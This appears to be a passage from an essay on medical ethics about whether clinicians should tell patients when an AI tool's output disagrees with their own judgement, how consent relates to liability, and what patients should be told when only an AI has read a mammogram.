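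Discretion over what to tell the patient seems reasonable when the clinician has formed her own view and the tool has only supplied some figures. It is harder to defend when the two disagree. One doctor had decided not to tell a patient that the computer suggested a vaginal birth, because this went against the doctor's own assessment. A member of the patient panel gave some support to such caution, saying they would lose confidence "all round" if a machine contradicted the clinician. When Madanay's survey participants knew that the AI advised immediate imaging, they also agreed less with a radiologist who wanted to wait.

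But a patient who loses some confidence after hearing about a real disagreement may be responding sensibly, and not telling her would deny her a say in what happens next. In the thyroid case, the endocrinologist could say that a computer program rated the nodule as suspicious, explain why she disagrees, and ask what the patient would like to do. She doesn't need to describe the software. A record of that conversation would also help the endocrinologist if the nodule later turned out to be cancer.

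Telling patients about AI should not become a way to pass liability to them. LaRocco and colleagues told respondents that the patient had consented to the AI agent, but respondents still assigned the patient the least responsibility in every case. A patient can agree to a tool's use without being able to judge how well it works on a particular scanner.

The case for disclosure is strongest when no clinician has looked at the result. People who receive a normal result usually assume a doctor has seen the scan, so they may put off seeking help for a new symptom. If an AI alone has cleared a woman's mammogram, her letter should say so, tell her how to ask for a radiologist to read the scan, and advise her to see a doctor about any new lump without waiting for her next screening.
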